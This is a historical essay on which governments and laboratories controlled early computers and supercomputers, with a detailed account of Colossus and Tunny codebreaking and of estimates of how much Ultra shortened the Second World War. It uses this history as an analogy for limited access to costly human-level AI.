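# Who Controlled Early Computers and Supercomputers, and What It Suggests About Costly Human-Level AI

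## Who held the first computers, and why the question matters for AI

Electronic digital computers date from the Second World War. For about thirty years afterwards, the fastest of them were in a small number of places: codebreaking agencies, nuclear weapons laboratories, an army ballistics laboratory, air defence centres, and later some weather centres and large firms. Everyone else used desk calculators, punched-card machines or slower commercial computers. A large literature covers how the early machines worked and who invented them. Less of it covers what their holders could do that others could not, how long that advantage lasted, and whether it made a difference in the end.

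Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a competent person, may at first cost so much to run that only a few governments and companies can use much of it. This would be a case of concentrated access, in which price, secrecy or law keeps all but a few organisations from using the most capable computing. Early computing went through such a period, and the records are good enough to check what came of it.

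### Why there were so few

A "computer" was originally a person who did long calculations by hand or with a desk calculator. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 9th* describes large groups of women producing artillery firing tables this way. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) reports that Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had a desk-calculator group of 25 people by 1944, the largest group in its Theoretical Division. The group's leader divided each problem into sections that different people could work on at once, and often had more than one person do the same section to catch mistakes.

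The electronic machines did this work with vacuum tubes, glass components that switch a current without moving parts. Tubes are fast, but they burn out. ENIAC, the first American electronic computer, had 19,000 of them, weighed over thirty tons and drew about 174 kilowatts. Its thousands of components all had to work at the same time. *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (U.S. Army Ordnance Corps, 1961) describes its first years of operation as difficult, with a huge programme of testing and preventive maintenance. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine, was smaller. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) puts the first one at about 1,600 tubes, many of which failed soon after the engineers switched it on.

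At first, nobody had a production line for computers. The University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built ENIAC component by component from June 1944. Most machines built in the next few years were also one-offs, so a program written for one was hard to use on another. Los Alamos built its MANIAC computer on a design from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but Foster Evans of Los Alamos had to finish one calculation on the Princeton machine because his code would not run on the MANIAC. Skilled people were scarce, as were parts. The British Post Office, whose engineers built Colossus, lost 8,500 of its 42,000 engineers to conscription. At Los Alamos, eight to ten people wrote all the programming systems for the laboratory's first commercial computer, an IBM 701.

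Governments paid for most early computing. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) estimates that the federal government provided roughly three-quarters of the funding for the computer field in the United States between 1945 and 1960. This spending was modest compared with spending on missiles or aircraft, at $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950, but it had great influence because the government was also the main customer. IBM built the 701 partly because it was assured that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one, and by August 1953 it had delivered six in the entire country. As late as 1961, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory could list every electronic stored-program computer in use in the United States.

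### Five machines

| Machine | Date | Owner or first buyer | Price at the time | Number built | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | February 1944 (first job) | Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre | No sale price | 10 | Attacking the German "Tunny" cipher |
| ENIAC | February 1946 (dedication) | US Army Ballistic Research Laboratory | $0.5–0.75 million | 1 | Firing tables; nuclear weapons calculations |
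| SAGE computer (AN/FSQ-7) | 1956 (prototype); 1963 (full deployment) | US Air Force | $30 million | 54–56 | Air defence |
| CDC 6600 | September 1964 (first delivery) | Livermore weapons laboratory | $7–10 million | About 100 | Scientific computing, including weapons work |
| Cray-1 | At Los Alamos by 1977 | Los Alamos | About $7.5 million | Series production | Weapons and energy research |

These figures are less precise than they look in a table, and none is adjusted for inflation. ENIAC began as a $61,700 contract for six months of research and a report, and nine supplements raised the total to $486,804. Lazarus and colleagues put the cost at about $750,000 and do not explain the difference. The $7.5 million figure for the Cray-1 comes from their estimate that it cost about ten times as much as ENIAC. The Cray-1 produced results about 100,000 times as fast.

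IBM's own history gives both 54 and 56 as the number of machines for SAGE, the network of radars and computers that was to direct the defence of North America against bombers. The lower number fits the deployment of two computers at each of 27 centres, and MITRE's *The SAGE Story* also counts 27, made up of 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres. The Computer History Museum lists the Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600 at $7 million in one catalogue entry, *CDC 6600 CPU cabinet (4 of 4)*, and at $10 million in another, *CDC 6600 operator console and quadrant*. *CDC 6600*, from UCAR, the consortium that manages the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, supports the lower figure. Colossus has no price because one arm of the British state built it for another. Churchill's chief military adviser authorised whatever staff and materials the job required.

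According to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign*, the 6600 sold beyond the usual government and military buyers. The atmospheric research centre had one running by the end of December 1965, fifteen months after Livermore received the first.

### Price, secrecy and law

Three separate barriers kept people away from these machines, and they did not all apply to the same ones.

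Price was a barrier to using every machine in the table that had a price. It excluded fewer users than the list of owners suggests, because machine time could be shared. Before the MANIAC was ready, Los Alamos ran weapons calculations on ENIAC, on an IBM machine in New York and on a National Bureau of Standards computer in Washington. But shared time was available mainly to people with connections. The mathematician John von Neumann, who set up the first ENIAC run for Los Alamos, was a consultant to both sides.

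Secrecy kept outsiders away from Colossus, which the public first heard of in 1976, 32 years after its first job. ENIAC was also a wartime secret, but only until its dedication in February 1946. Secrecy about methods can matter more than secrecy about hardware. The Americans had the money and the engineers to build their own codebreaking machines. Bell Labs built one called Madame X for the US Army for a million dollars, but it accomplished little. Haigh and Priestley trace the failure to the design phase, when Britain was refusing to share its techniques for attacking Enigma, the other main German cipher, even with its American allies.

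Legal restrictions began to affect who held computers once the machines were for sale. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist states through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Export controls like these affected the CDC 6600 and the Cray-1, which a foreign customer with enough money could otherwise have ordered. They had little effect on Colossus or ENIAC, which were never for sale, or on the SAGE computers, which IBM built to order for the military.

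### What counts as an advantage

Having the best computer is different from having an advantage, which can mean at least three things. The holder might be able to do something its rivals cannot do at all. It might do something they can also do, but sooner. Or the machine might change the final outcome of a war, an arms race or a market.

Bomb design shows the difference between the first two. Calculating an implosion, the inward squeeze that sets off a plutonium bomb, took several months on the punched-card equipment at Los Alamos. The MANIAC did it in a few days, and by the 1970s a CDC 7600 needed only a few hours. But the designers of the first atomic bombs had built working weapons with only desk calculators and punched cards, so electronic computers sped up this job but were not necessary for it.

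Speed does sometimes create a new capability. SAGE had to combine radar reports and guide interceptors while the bombers were still in the air, which no room full of human computers could have done. But SAGE and ENIAC, though both technical firsts, did little for the problems that had justified their funding. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles, which made its value questionable, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. *From Mars to Minerva* (Seidel 1996) notes that ENIAC was finished too late to calculate the wartime ballistic tables it was built for, and that its first application was to a hydrogen bomb design.

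So the same four questions apply to every case:

1. Who had access to the machine?
2. What did it let them do?
3. How long did the lead last?
4. Did the outcome change?

The third, lead time, is the time between the first holder's use of a capability and a rival's use of an equivalent one. It differs from how long a secret is kept. Britain concealed Colossus for 32 years, but the machine was so closely fitted to one German cipher that, in Haigh and Priestley's judgement, it was obsolete the moment Germany surrendered. Lead time also differs from how long a model stays the fastest in the world. The 6600 was the fastest until 1969, and by then a rival could have owned one for years.

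### Training, inference and the price of running an AI

Developers use training compute to make an AI model. They run vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. This is mostly a one-off cost. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and somebody has to pay for it again with every task. A model that reasons at length before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, uses more inference compute per task and often gives a better answer.

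The first human-level AI might be costly to run. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that if developers can get more ability by spending more on each task, the first system to match a competent person may do so only at a very high cost per task, perhaps more than the person would charge. Its owner could then afford to run relatively few copies.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that rapid growth in this kind of inference spending would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. It would also make open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run them, somewhat less important. Publication ends the secrecy, but running the models still costs money. The argument applies to computing spent on outside users' tasks. If a laboratory instead spent the extra inference on training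 its next model, the paper finds that the effects would be more ambiguous and could include a form of recursive self-improvement.

Running costs also limited access to the early computers, even for people at the organizations that had them. Programmers at Los Alamos in the 1950s got the IBM 701 for two to five minutes at a time during the day. Long jobs ran at night, for half an hour to more than four hours, and senior managers sometimes had to decide who got the night hours when too many people wanted them.

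### What the evidence can bear

No single kind of source answers all four questions, and some are much better on one than on another.

- Machine and laboratory archives are the best guide to who ran what, and when. They also correct memories. Tommy Flowers, the engineer behind Colossus, recalled that his machine took Bletchley Park by surprise; Haigh and Priestley found memos from the time in which its managers were discussing the design and waiting for delivery. An archive cannot contain the war that would have happened without the machine.
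- Counterfactual estimates try to fill that gap. They are reasoned guesses at how events would have gone had one factor, such as a machine, been missing. Nobody can test them directly, so the assumptions deserve more attention than the headline number.
- If a country with poorer computers got the same result at about the same time, better computers were not necessary for it. That is a strong inference, and comparisons between countries are the only way to get it. The trouble is that countries also differ in spies, money, talent and priorities.
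- Programme records (contracts, budgets, deployment dates) are good on cost and on which firms gained. For a defence system that never faced an attack, they leave open how well it would have worked.
- Intelligence reports tell us what one government believed about another's computers. The belief matters for explaining policy even where it was wrong.
- Technical assessments of export limits deal with controllability: how far the spread of a technology can be stopped in practice, given its size, the number of sellers, resale and substitutes. They go out of date as quickly as the hardware does.
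- Price and access statistics give the clearest measure of how long a machine stayed out of ordinary reach, and almost none of what its holders did with it in the meantime.
- Arguments by analogy are the only bridge from any of this to AI. They can suggest what to look for, but each one depends on a claim that the two cases are alike in the respect that matters, and that claim needs evidence about AI as well as about old computers.

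## Machine records: what the Bletchley Park codebreaking machines added

Bletchley Park used machines against two main German ciphers. Enigma protected radio messages to submarines, ships and forces in the field. Tunny protected the radio teleprinter links between the German high command and its army groups. The machines used against the two ciphers had little in common, and only the work on Tunny led to Colossus.

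The Bombe was the electromechanical machine used against Enigma. A codebreaker guessed some words that a message probably contained, and the Bombe ran through possible Enigma settings, stopping wherever one could have turned those words into the intercepted letters. People then checked each stop. Thomas Haigh's *Colossal Genius*, a 2017 column in Communications of the ACM, puts the number built at about 200. The codebreakers had expected to need far fewer. Alan Turing, who designed the Bombe with Gordon Welchman from Polish ideas, reportedly boasted in 1940 that ten would keep Enigma broken. In early 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines. According to Haigh and Priestley, this multiplied the work of finding a setting about fiftyfold, and the existing Bombes could not keep up.

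### How Tunny worked

A teleprinter sends each character as five on-or-off signals, one on each of five channels. Written as 1s and 0s, M is 00111 and N is 00110. The Tunny machine, made by the Lorenz company, produced a second stream of characters, the key, and added it to the message channel by channel. Two equal digits add to 0 and two different digits add to 1, so M plus N gives 00001, which is T. Adding N to T gives M again, so a receiving machine that produced the same key decrypted the message automatically.

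The key came from twelve wheels with small cams around their rims. Each cam could be on or off, and Times Higher Education's *The titans who won key battle* counts 501 of them. Each channel had two wheels, which Bletchley Park called chi and psi. The five chi wheels had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions, and all moved one step with every character. The five psi wheels moved irregularly, either all stepping together or all standing still. The other two wheels, called motor wheels, controlled when the psi wheels moved.

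To read a message, the codebreakers needed the pattern of cams on each wheel and each wheel's starting position. Finding the patterns was called "wheel breaking". At first the Germans changed most patterns only monthly or quarterly, so the codebreakers could use the patterns they found on many messages. Finding the starting positions was called "wheel setting" and had to be done again for each message.

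Nobody at Bletchley Park had seen a Tunny machine, but the codebreakers there worked out its design from a German operator's mistake. On 30 August 1941 the operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice with the same wheel positions, abbreviating some words the second time. *Colossus*, an illustrated history by the philosopher Jack Copeland, describes how John Tiltman, an army codebreaker, added the two encrypted versions together, which cancelled the key, and spent ten days guessing words until he had both texts. This gave him the key. Bill Tutte, a young chemist turned mathematician, noticed a regularity in it every 41 characters, and by January 1942 he and his colleagues had worked out all twelve wheels.

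From July to October 1942, hand methods were enough for a section under Ralph Tester, the "Testery", to read nearly every message it received, because German operators sent the start positions unencrypted at the head of each message. When they stopped doing this in the autumn, the Testery had to rely on finding pairs of messages sent with the same positions, and such pairs were becoming rare.

Hand methods still produced some important results after that. Copeland reprints a decrypt of 25 April 1943 in which the commander of German Army Group South described Soviet strength around Kursk, ahead of the German offensive there that July. London sent Stalin a report based on it on 30 April. The first machine for attacking Tunny did not run until June, so neither it nor Colossus contributed.

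### Tutte's method

In November 1942 Tutte found a way to set the chi wheels without relying on a German mistake. It depends on comparing each character with the next, writing 0 for each channel where the digit stays the same and 1 where it changes. Codebreakers called the result the delta of the stream.

When the psi wheels stood still, they added the same thing to two successive characters, so their delta was 0 and they dropped out of the calculation. Some deltas were also more common than others in the German text, partly because "ei" is a common pair of letters and operators often pressed the shift keys twice to make sure that they had worked. Haigh's column lists the five most common deltas in a sample of decrypted messages. In all five, the digits for channels 1 and 2 were equal, so they added to 0.

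Write C for the encrypted message, P for the original text, χ and ψ for what the two sets of wheels contributed, and Δ for delta. For the first two channels:

Δ(C₁ + C₂) = Δ(P₁ + P₂) + Δ(χ₁ + χ₂) + Δ(ψ₁ + ψ₂)

Copeland gives Tutte's figures. The psi term was 0 about 70% of the time and the text term about 60%. If the two are independent, they cancel out in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of places, close to the 55% that Copeland gives for the agreement in favourable cases. So the encrypted message and the true chi stream agreed slightly more often than the 50% that chance would produce, and the codebreakers could look for that excess:

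1. Pick a start position for each of the first two chi wheels. There are 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs.
2. Run through the whole message and count the places where its delta agrees with the delta of those two wheels.
3. Do this for every pair and keep the one with the highest count.
4. Find the other three chi wheels in a similar way.

The excess is small, so the message has to be long. With 3,000 characters, a wrong pair of positions should score about 1,500 and the right pair 1,620 to 1,650. Chance spreads the wrong scores with a standard deviation of about 27, so the highest of the 1,270 wrong scores would probably be about 1,590, still below the right pair's. With only 500 characters, the right pair would score 270 to 275 and the highest wrong score would be about 286, so the method would usually fail.

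### What the method saved and what the machines saved

The five chi wheels have 41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23 possible settings, about 22 million. Tutte's method took the wheels a few at a time and needed about 2,400 passes through the message if all went well. The table gives running times for the same 3,000-character message on Heath Robinson, the prototype of June 1943, and on two versions of Colossus. The times exclude preparation, repeats and breakdowns.

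| Search | Passes | Heath Robinson (2,000 characters a second) | First Colossus (5,000 a second) | Later Colossus (equivalent to 25,000 a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two chi wheels, Tutte's method | 1,271 | 32 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| All five chi wheels, Tutte's method | About 2,400 | 1 hour | 24 minutes | 5 minutes |
| All five chi wheels, every joint setting | About 22 million | 383 days | 153 days | 31 days |

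Tutte's method cut the work about 9,000-fold. The first Colossus ran 2.5 times as fast as Heath Robinson. Without Tutte's method, even a later Colossus would have taken a month on one message.

But the method was no use without a machine. A person comparing one character a second, without sleep, would need 44 days for the first two wheels alone. Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician who ran the machine section, estimated several hundred years for a single long message. That seems high for a message of 3,000 characters, but even 44 days would have been too slow for military traffic.

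### The measured gain

Heath Robinson read two loops of paper tape at once, one with the message and one with the wheel sequence. The tapes stretched, tore and fell out of step, and the machine sometimes gave different results for the same problem. Flowers's Colossus read only the message from tape and generated the wheel sequence electronically.

According to Haigh's column, Newman's section was setting four or five messages a day in February 1944 and 20 a day by March, when the first Colossus was still not fully working. Haigh and Priestley found a memo of 12 March in which Newman put Colossus at around 15 messages a day and each working Robinson at one. Copeland says only that Colossus "immediately doubled" output. These figures are not fully comparable, because Haigh's cover the whole section and Newman's compare single machines, but a fourfold rise for the section within weeks looks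 well supported.

The 15 to 1 ratio is much greater than the difference in tape speed. The remaining factor of six came largely from convenience. Operators no longer had to punch a new tape for each set of wheel patterns or keep two tapes in step, and they could change a run by flipping switches. They also got faster with practice, and experienced codebreakers wrote down decision trees for newer ones to follow.

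In March 1943, Newman expected 50 messages a day from Colossus, the electronic machine, and six to eight from the simpler Robinson. Both fell far short, which Haigh and Priestley suggest may be because the Germans added another encryption step that December. But Colossus's advantage over the Robinson was about twice what Newman had predicted, and it was doing most of the section's work despite missing its forecast.

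A message that had been "set" also could not yet be read. Colossus printed counts rather than German text, and the Testery usually still had to find the settings of the psi and motor wheels by hand, which took about an hour if things went well.

### Why tighter German security made the machines more valuable

The Germans began changing all the wheel patterns every day in July 1944, according to Haigh, or on 1 August, according to Copeland. Breaking a link's patterns had previously opened up a month of its messages, but the same effort now opened up only one day's. At the time of the Normandy landings the British knew of 26 links, so reading even a fraction of them would take many times more wheel breaking than before.

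Hand methods could not meet this need. Turing had devised one for wheel breaking in 1942, but it needed two messages sent with the same wheel positions, and the extra encryption step of December 1943 had made such pairs unreadable. The codebreakers used Tutte's statistics instead. The first two chi wheels return to the same joint position every 1,271 characters, so a message of about 15,000 characters has about a dozen characters for each position. The codebreakers tallied the deltas in a 41 by 31 table, worked out likely cam patterns from the totals, then tested and improved those patterns over many runs on Colossus.

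They were ready as much by luck as by foresight. In February 1944 two of Newman's staff, Donald Michie and Jack Good, had found a way to use the first Colossus for wheel breaking, partly because Flowers had given it more switches and plugs than its original job required. The second machine, working from 1 June, had a special panel for the task. Eventually three Colossi were used only for wheel breaking.

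So the German changes hurt codebreakers with machines much less than they would have hurt codebreakers working by hand. Even a rival that had matched Bletchley Park in 1942 would, with only hand methods, have been further behind at the end of 1944 than a year earlier. But a single Colossus in its original form would not have provided this advantage, which came from revising methods and machines together for two years.

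There were also ciphers that no amount of machinery could break. Another German teleprinter cipher, which the British called Thrasher, probably used a random key tape that was never reused, and Copeland describes it as unbreakable. The British could break Tunny with Colossus because Tunny's psi wheels all moved or all stopped together. If the designers had let the wheels move separately, Tutte's method would not have worked.

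### The people around the machines

The records also show that people and other machines did much of the work. A station at Knockholt in Kent intercepted the messages and cleaned up the tapes, and it had to be far more accurate than hand codebreaking had required. Women of the naval service operated Colossus, usually with a male codebreaker who read each result and chose the next run. The Testery's linguists also worked on the messages, other women typed them into decrypting machines, and translators and intelligence staff took over from there. A punched-card index kept track of it all. The British could not intercept messages that the Germans sent by land line instead of radio.

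By early 1945 more than 10,000 people worked directly on British codebreaking, according to Haigh, and most of them were women. That total covers Enigma and other ciphers as well as Tunny. Newman's section had started with one codebreaker, two engineers and 16 women operators. Ten machines cannot be credited with everything this organisation produced, but after 1943 the same people could not have produced it without them, because the machines were by then essential to all the Tunny work. Any estimate of how far codebreaking shortened the war is counterfactual.

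### The American machines that failed

The United States commissioned dozens of special codebreaking machines during the war, and Haigh finds that almost all of the most ambitious ones were late, abandoned or too unreliable to use. Haigh and Priestley take many of the details from *It Wasn't All Magic* (Burke 2002), an official history for the National Security Agency, which released it in 2013 with some parts still secret.

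| Machine | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Freak | Paper tape, electronic counters and a memory of 7,000 condensers | Begun in mid-1942; abandoned after two years |
| Amber | Electronics with microfilm | 800 tests a second against a target of 335,000; the first of 20 arrived after the Allied victory |
| 5202 | Similar to Colossus, but with film | Still in testing when the war ended |
| Superscritcher | More than 3,500 tubes simulating Enigma's rotors | Too late for wartime use |
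| Dayton Bombes | Electromechanical, with hundreds of tubes in each | 121 delivered from mid-1943; successful |

Burke's *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document* describes a machine that Vannevar Bush of MIT built for the US Navy's codebreakers in 1938. Bush had relied on graduate students for serious engineering, and the machine was unreliable. The Navy group entered the war with only a handful of IBM electromechanical machines.

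Haigh and Priestley offer two explanations for the British success. The Post Office engineers came from telephone exchanges, where equipment had to run day and night without attention, and they worked closely with the people who knew how to attack the cipher. The American record supports the second explanation. Bell Labs' Madame X had failed for lack of Britain's Enigma methods. NCR designed its Dayton Bombes after the two countries agreed to share those methods, and these machines worked.

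The engineering explanation needs some care, because the British had failures too. Flowers also pressed for electronic sensing on a faster Bombe, but Welchman, who ran the largest Enigma group, concluded that Flowers's arguments were weak. Most of Britain's high-speed Bombes ended up using a rival design with ordinary relays. Flowers was probably wrong about electronics for Enigma, though he was right about them for Tunny. The Enigma case is easy to forget because only his Tunny work produced a famous machine.

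The Americans still had other equipment when their efforts with electronics failed. The US Army's codebreakers used close to 400 IBM punched-card machines and a million cards a day, with 1,200 people in the tabulating rooms by the end of the war. Walter Jacobs, an American posted to Bletchley Park, warned his superiors that special machines took many months to build and that nothing could replace them in the meantime. General-purpose equipment was slower at any one job but was already available.

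An outsider in 1944 would therefore have needed more than tubes and money to catch up. The Freak team began before anyone had conceived Colossus, used the same combination of paper tape and electronic counters, and never got a reliable machine. Tutte's method and a few Post Office engineers would have helped them more than a larger budget.

### Who knew, and what survived

Britain kept Colossus secret from the public and from most of its own codebreakers, but it told its main ally, the United States. An American officer at Bletchley Park was reporting on the improved Colossus by 23 February 1944, less than three weeks after the first Colossus did its first job. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, passed raw Tunny decrypts to Moscow, so the Soviet Union got some of the benefit of the codebreaking without building any machine.

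At the end of the war Britain offered the United States a Colossus. The Americans declined it and asked for a Robinson, which was much slower but could compare any two tapes, while Colossus was limited to Tunny. British intelligence kept four Robinsons and later built four more.

Of the ten Colossi, British intelligence dismantled eight and kept two, which moved to Bletchley Park's peacetime successor, GCHQ. Copeland says GCHQ used them to check that random key tapes for British ciphers were random, and later for training. He writes that one was dismantled in 1959 and believes the other stopped in 1960. Crypto Museum's *Colossus* gives those years in one place and the mid or late 1960s in another. It also shows photographs from 1963, which GCHQ released in January 2024, so at least one machine was still standing in 1963.

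Information about the machines came out over 25 years. The government released captioned photographs in 1975, and by 1983 it had let Flowers publish a description of the first machine's hardware, on condition that he did not explain what the machine did. American files explaining this appeared in 1996. The full British account, which three of the codebreakers wrote in 1945, stayed secret until June 2000 and is now in print as Good, Michie and Timms (2015), *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park*. The method stayed secret at least 13 years longer than the hardware. This made some sense, because an attack on Tunny could still teach people something long after the machine was scrapped. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie points out in an introductory essay to the book that Tunny resembled the binary ciphers that later dominated the field more than Enigma did.

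### Did the secrecy hold back British computing?

Copeland thinks it did. He says Churchill ordered the Colossi broken up, and calls this a heavy blow to science and British industry. He thinks the engineers could quickly have adapted the machines for peacetime research. Elsewhere, he has suggested that the internet and the personal computer might have come a decade or more earlier.

Haigh and Priestley disagree, and cite a June 1945 document in which Newman wrote that there would be no further use for Colossi once the Tunny work ended. He recommended keeping two, saving the counters and tape readers from the others for computing research, and sending the wheel circuits back to be broken up. Newman was about to start a computer laboratory, so he had good reason to ask for whole machines if he thought they would help. Racks of Colossus parts did go to his laboratory in Manchester.

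Part of the disagreement is over what Colossus was. Copeland calls it the first large-scale electronic computer. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, call the usual description of it as a programmable computer a misconception, which they trace partly to the years when nobody could check what it did. The machine had no hardware for arithmetic, and its basic sequence of operations was fixed. The Society for the History of Technology (2019) praised the article in a prize citation as a well-researched challenge to the claim that Colossus came first. Some evidence supports Copeland. Good recalled using a surviving Colossus to run a job for which the National Security Agency had planned to build a new machine, and GCHQ's own history mentions attempts to adapt the machines to more general tasks, "some more successful than others". But these uses were within codebreaking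 and do not make Colossus a machine for physicists or engineers.

Haigh and Priestley have the better case on the hardware. The loss of knowledge is harder to judge. Colossus proved that well over a thousand tubes could work together reliably, and few British engineers outside the secret project knew this. But the larger ENIAC was public within months of the war's end, so this did not stay hidden for long. The people who mattered most for British computing already knew. Newman's laboratory ran the first stored-program computer in June 1948. Turing designed another, the ACE, for the National Physical Laboratory and asked Flowers to build it. A backlog of work on the national telephone system, not secrecy, prevented him from building it. A pilot version of the ACE ran in May 1950 and was for some time the fastest computer in the world.

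Flowers himself clearly lost out because of the secrecy, as he had to listen to the acclaim for ENIAC without being able to mention that he had built a large electronic machine two years earlier. British industry may also have lost sales or investment because nobody could point to Colossus, but neither side has shown whether it did.

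## Counterfactual estimates: how much codebreaking changed the war

Colossus let Bletchley Park read more Tunny messages, but the number of messages does not measure their value. Historians have mostly assessed the value of Ultra as a whole. Ultra was the wartime name for intelligence from decrypting the more important enemy ciphers, and it covered Enigma, Tunny and an Italian machine cipher. Estimates of how much it shortened the war in Europe range from several months to four years.

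The longest estimates come from Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park from 1939 to 1946 and was later the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a lecture at King's College London, Hinsley (1992) said that historians can establish from the files what Ultra contained, when commanders received it and what they did next. To learn what difference this made, historians must also work out how the war would have gone without Ultra. Hinsley called this exercise difficult and even dubious, but he saw no other way to measure Ultra's value.

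### The evidence from the Atlantic and North Africa

Bletchley Park broke the German navy's Enigma in June 1941 and read it with little delay until the end of January 1942. The British used the decrypts, known as Ultra, to steer convoys away from waiting U-boats. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month from July to December, although more of them were at sea. Hinsley cites a calculation that, allowing for the additional U-boats, Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships.

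The fall in sinkings accounts for only about two-thirds of this saving. The rest depends on the assumption that without Ultra the monthly losses would have risen to about 370,000 tons. Some of the fall came from Germany moving 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley credits Ultra with that too, because Germany sent them in response to Ultra-guided attacks on Axis supply ships.

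The events that followed partly support him. In February 1942 the U-boats switched to the four-rotor Enigma, and Bletchley Park could not read it until December. Losses on the convoy routes rose steeply when the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic that autumn. They dropped after Bletchley Park broke the cipher, even though the number of U-boats kept growing. But in March 1943 losses were close to crisis level again despite Ultra, because there were now too many U-boats for convoys to steer around.

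In North Africa, the British learned from Italian decrypts when supply ships were sailing for Rommel's army. During the British offensive of late 1941, the share of these ships they sank rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The speed of decryption also mattered. When the battle of Gazala began in May 1942, Bletchley Park was reading the German army's Enigma at least a week late. The delay fell to about a day in early June, midway through the battle. The British lost and retreated into Egypt, but they stopped Rommel at Alamein in July. Their commander, Claude Auchinleck, thought that Rommel would have reached Cairo without Ultra, and Hinsley agreed.

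### Where Ultra was not decisive

Hinsley gave Ultra little credit for anything before the spring of 1941, and none for the Battle of Britain. Copeland's *How Different Would the World Be Today if Turing Had Not Broken the German Codes?* lists the breaking of the German air force's Enigma among the things that saved Britain in 1940, but Hinsley, who had gone through the files for the official history, found no substance in such claims.

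Good intelligence also did not always win battles. The British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete in May 1941, but the Germans still took the island, with heavy losses. When the British attacked at Alamein in October 1942, Ultra had helped them sink 45 per cent of the cargo sent to Rommel that month. Hinsley still thought Ultra mattered less than their advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. After the battle, they failed to cut off Rommel's retreat despite a continuous supply of Ultra.

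The Allies defeated the U-boats in the spring of 1943 partly because aircraft now covered the mid-Atlantic gap, escorts had better radar and direction finding, and small carriers hunted submarines. Hinsley thought that Ultra made all of these more effective, but that the Allied offensive against the U-boats would have been impossible without them. In late 1944 the Allies had intelligence that might have averted the defeat at Arnhem and the surprise of the German offensive in the Ardennes, but did not consider it carefully enough.

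### Hinsley's war without Ultra

The closing part of the 1992 lecture is a chain of conditional steps:

1. Rommel takes Egypt in the summer of 1942, and Britain loses Malta as well.
2. If the Allies stay in the Mediterranean, they need at least a year longer to conquer North Africa, which they actually did in May 1943. This rules out a landing in Normandy in 1944.
3. If they turn to the Channel instead, the U-boats hold them up. They eventually win in the Atlantic by building ships and destroying submarines, but too late for 1944. Hinsley thought 1946 a reasonable date for the landing.
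4. If they try in 1945 anyway, they face finished coastal defences, V-weapon attacks on Britain, and new German submarines and jet aircraft. The landing either fails or has to wait.

He did not give a total in that lecture, but he did in a Cambridge talk the following year, also called *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993). He said at one point that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four, but at another he described four years as only possible.

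Two of the four years follow fairly directly from Hinsley's steps. The real campaign took eleven months from the landing to Germany's surrender, so at the same pace, a landing in mid-1946 would have ended the war in spring 1947. For the war to last another two years, the Allies would have had to advance much more slowly across France and Germany. Hinsley expected this but gave no calculation.

Hinsley's lowest estimate is in a fellow historian's memoir of him. According to *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* (Langhorne, 2017), he thought the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without Ultra, and might have lasted as much as two. The Cambridge figure has become the famous one, but according to a reader's letter to the journal Cryptologia, which appears in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, he gave it in a talk to a general audience and did not know that the journal would print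 it. The letter also corrects his claim that reading the German secret service's Enigma led to the capture of every spy who reached Britain. Agents were arriving from September 1940, but the first such decrypt was in December 1941.

Hinsley consistently thought that Germany would have lost even without codebreaking. He reasoned that Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, that the Soviet Union had survived the German invasion, and that Germany was going to lose once the United States had also joined the war. The BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* says that, according to the official history, the outcome would have been uncertain without codebreaking, but Hinsley did not say this in either lecture.

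### Ferris, the atomic bomb and the size of the gap

John Ferris of the University of Calgary wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, *Behind the Enigma* (2020), with extensive access to the agency's secret files. In a CNN report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, he accepts that codebreaking made victory easier and brought it forward by several months, but he calls anything more "just unrealistic". He argues that intelligence cannot win a war on its own because someone still has to supply the force. He told the BBC that Germany was more successful at codebreaking early in the war because British communications were so insecure.

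Tony Comer, GCHQ's departmental historian until 2020, called the "Bletchley Myth" "tosh" in an interview with Lomas (*Profiles in intelligence*, 2022). He summed up the myth as the belief that a few eccentrics broke Enigma and that Ultra was a significant factor in the Allied victory.

Neither man explained his reasoning in these interviews, so "several months" is harder to check than Hinsley's four steps. But they have some credibility as critics. Ferris thinks the "cult of Bletchley" has protected GCHQ and improved its reputation, so the agency's historians had no obvious reason to play down Bletchley's role.

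The atomic bomb is the biggest difficulty for the longer estimates. Copeland points out that the war could have ended at about the same time even if Enigma and Tunny had stayed secure, because the Allies might have dropped an atomic bomb on Berlin in 1945. He suggests May, which is too early because the first test was in July. But the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August, three months after Germany surrendered. If a bomb had ended the European war that month, Ultra would have shortened the war by about three months. This would fit Ferris's estimate, although Ferris did not mention the bomb in either interview.

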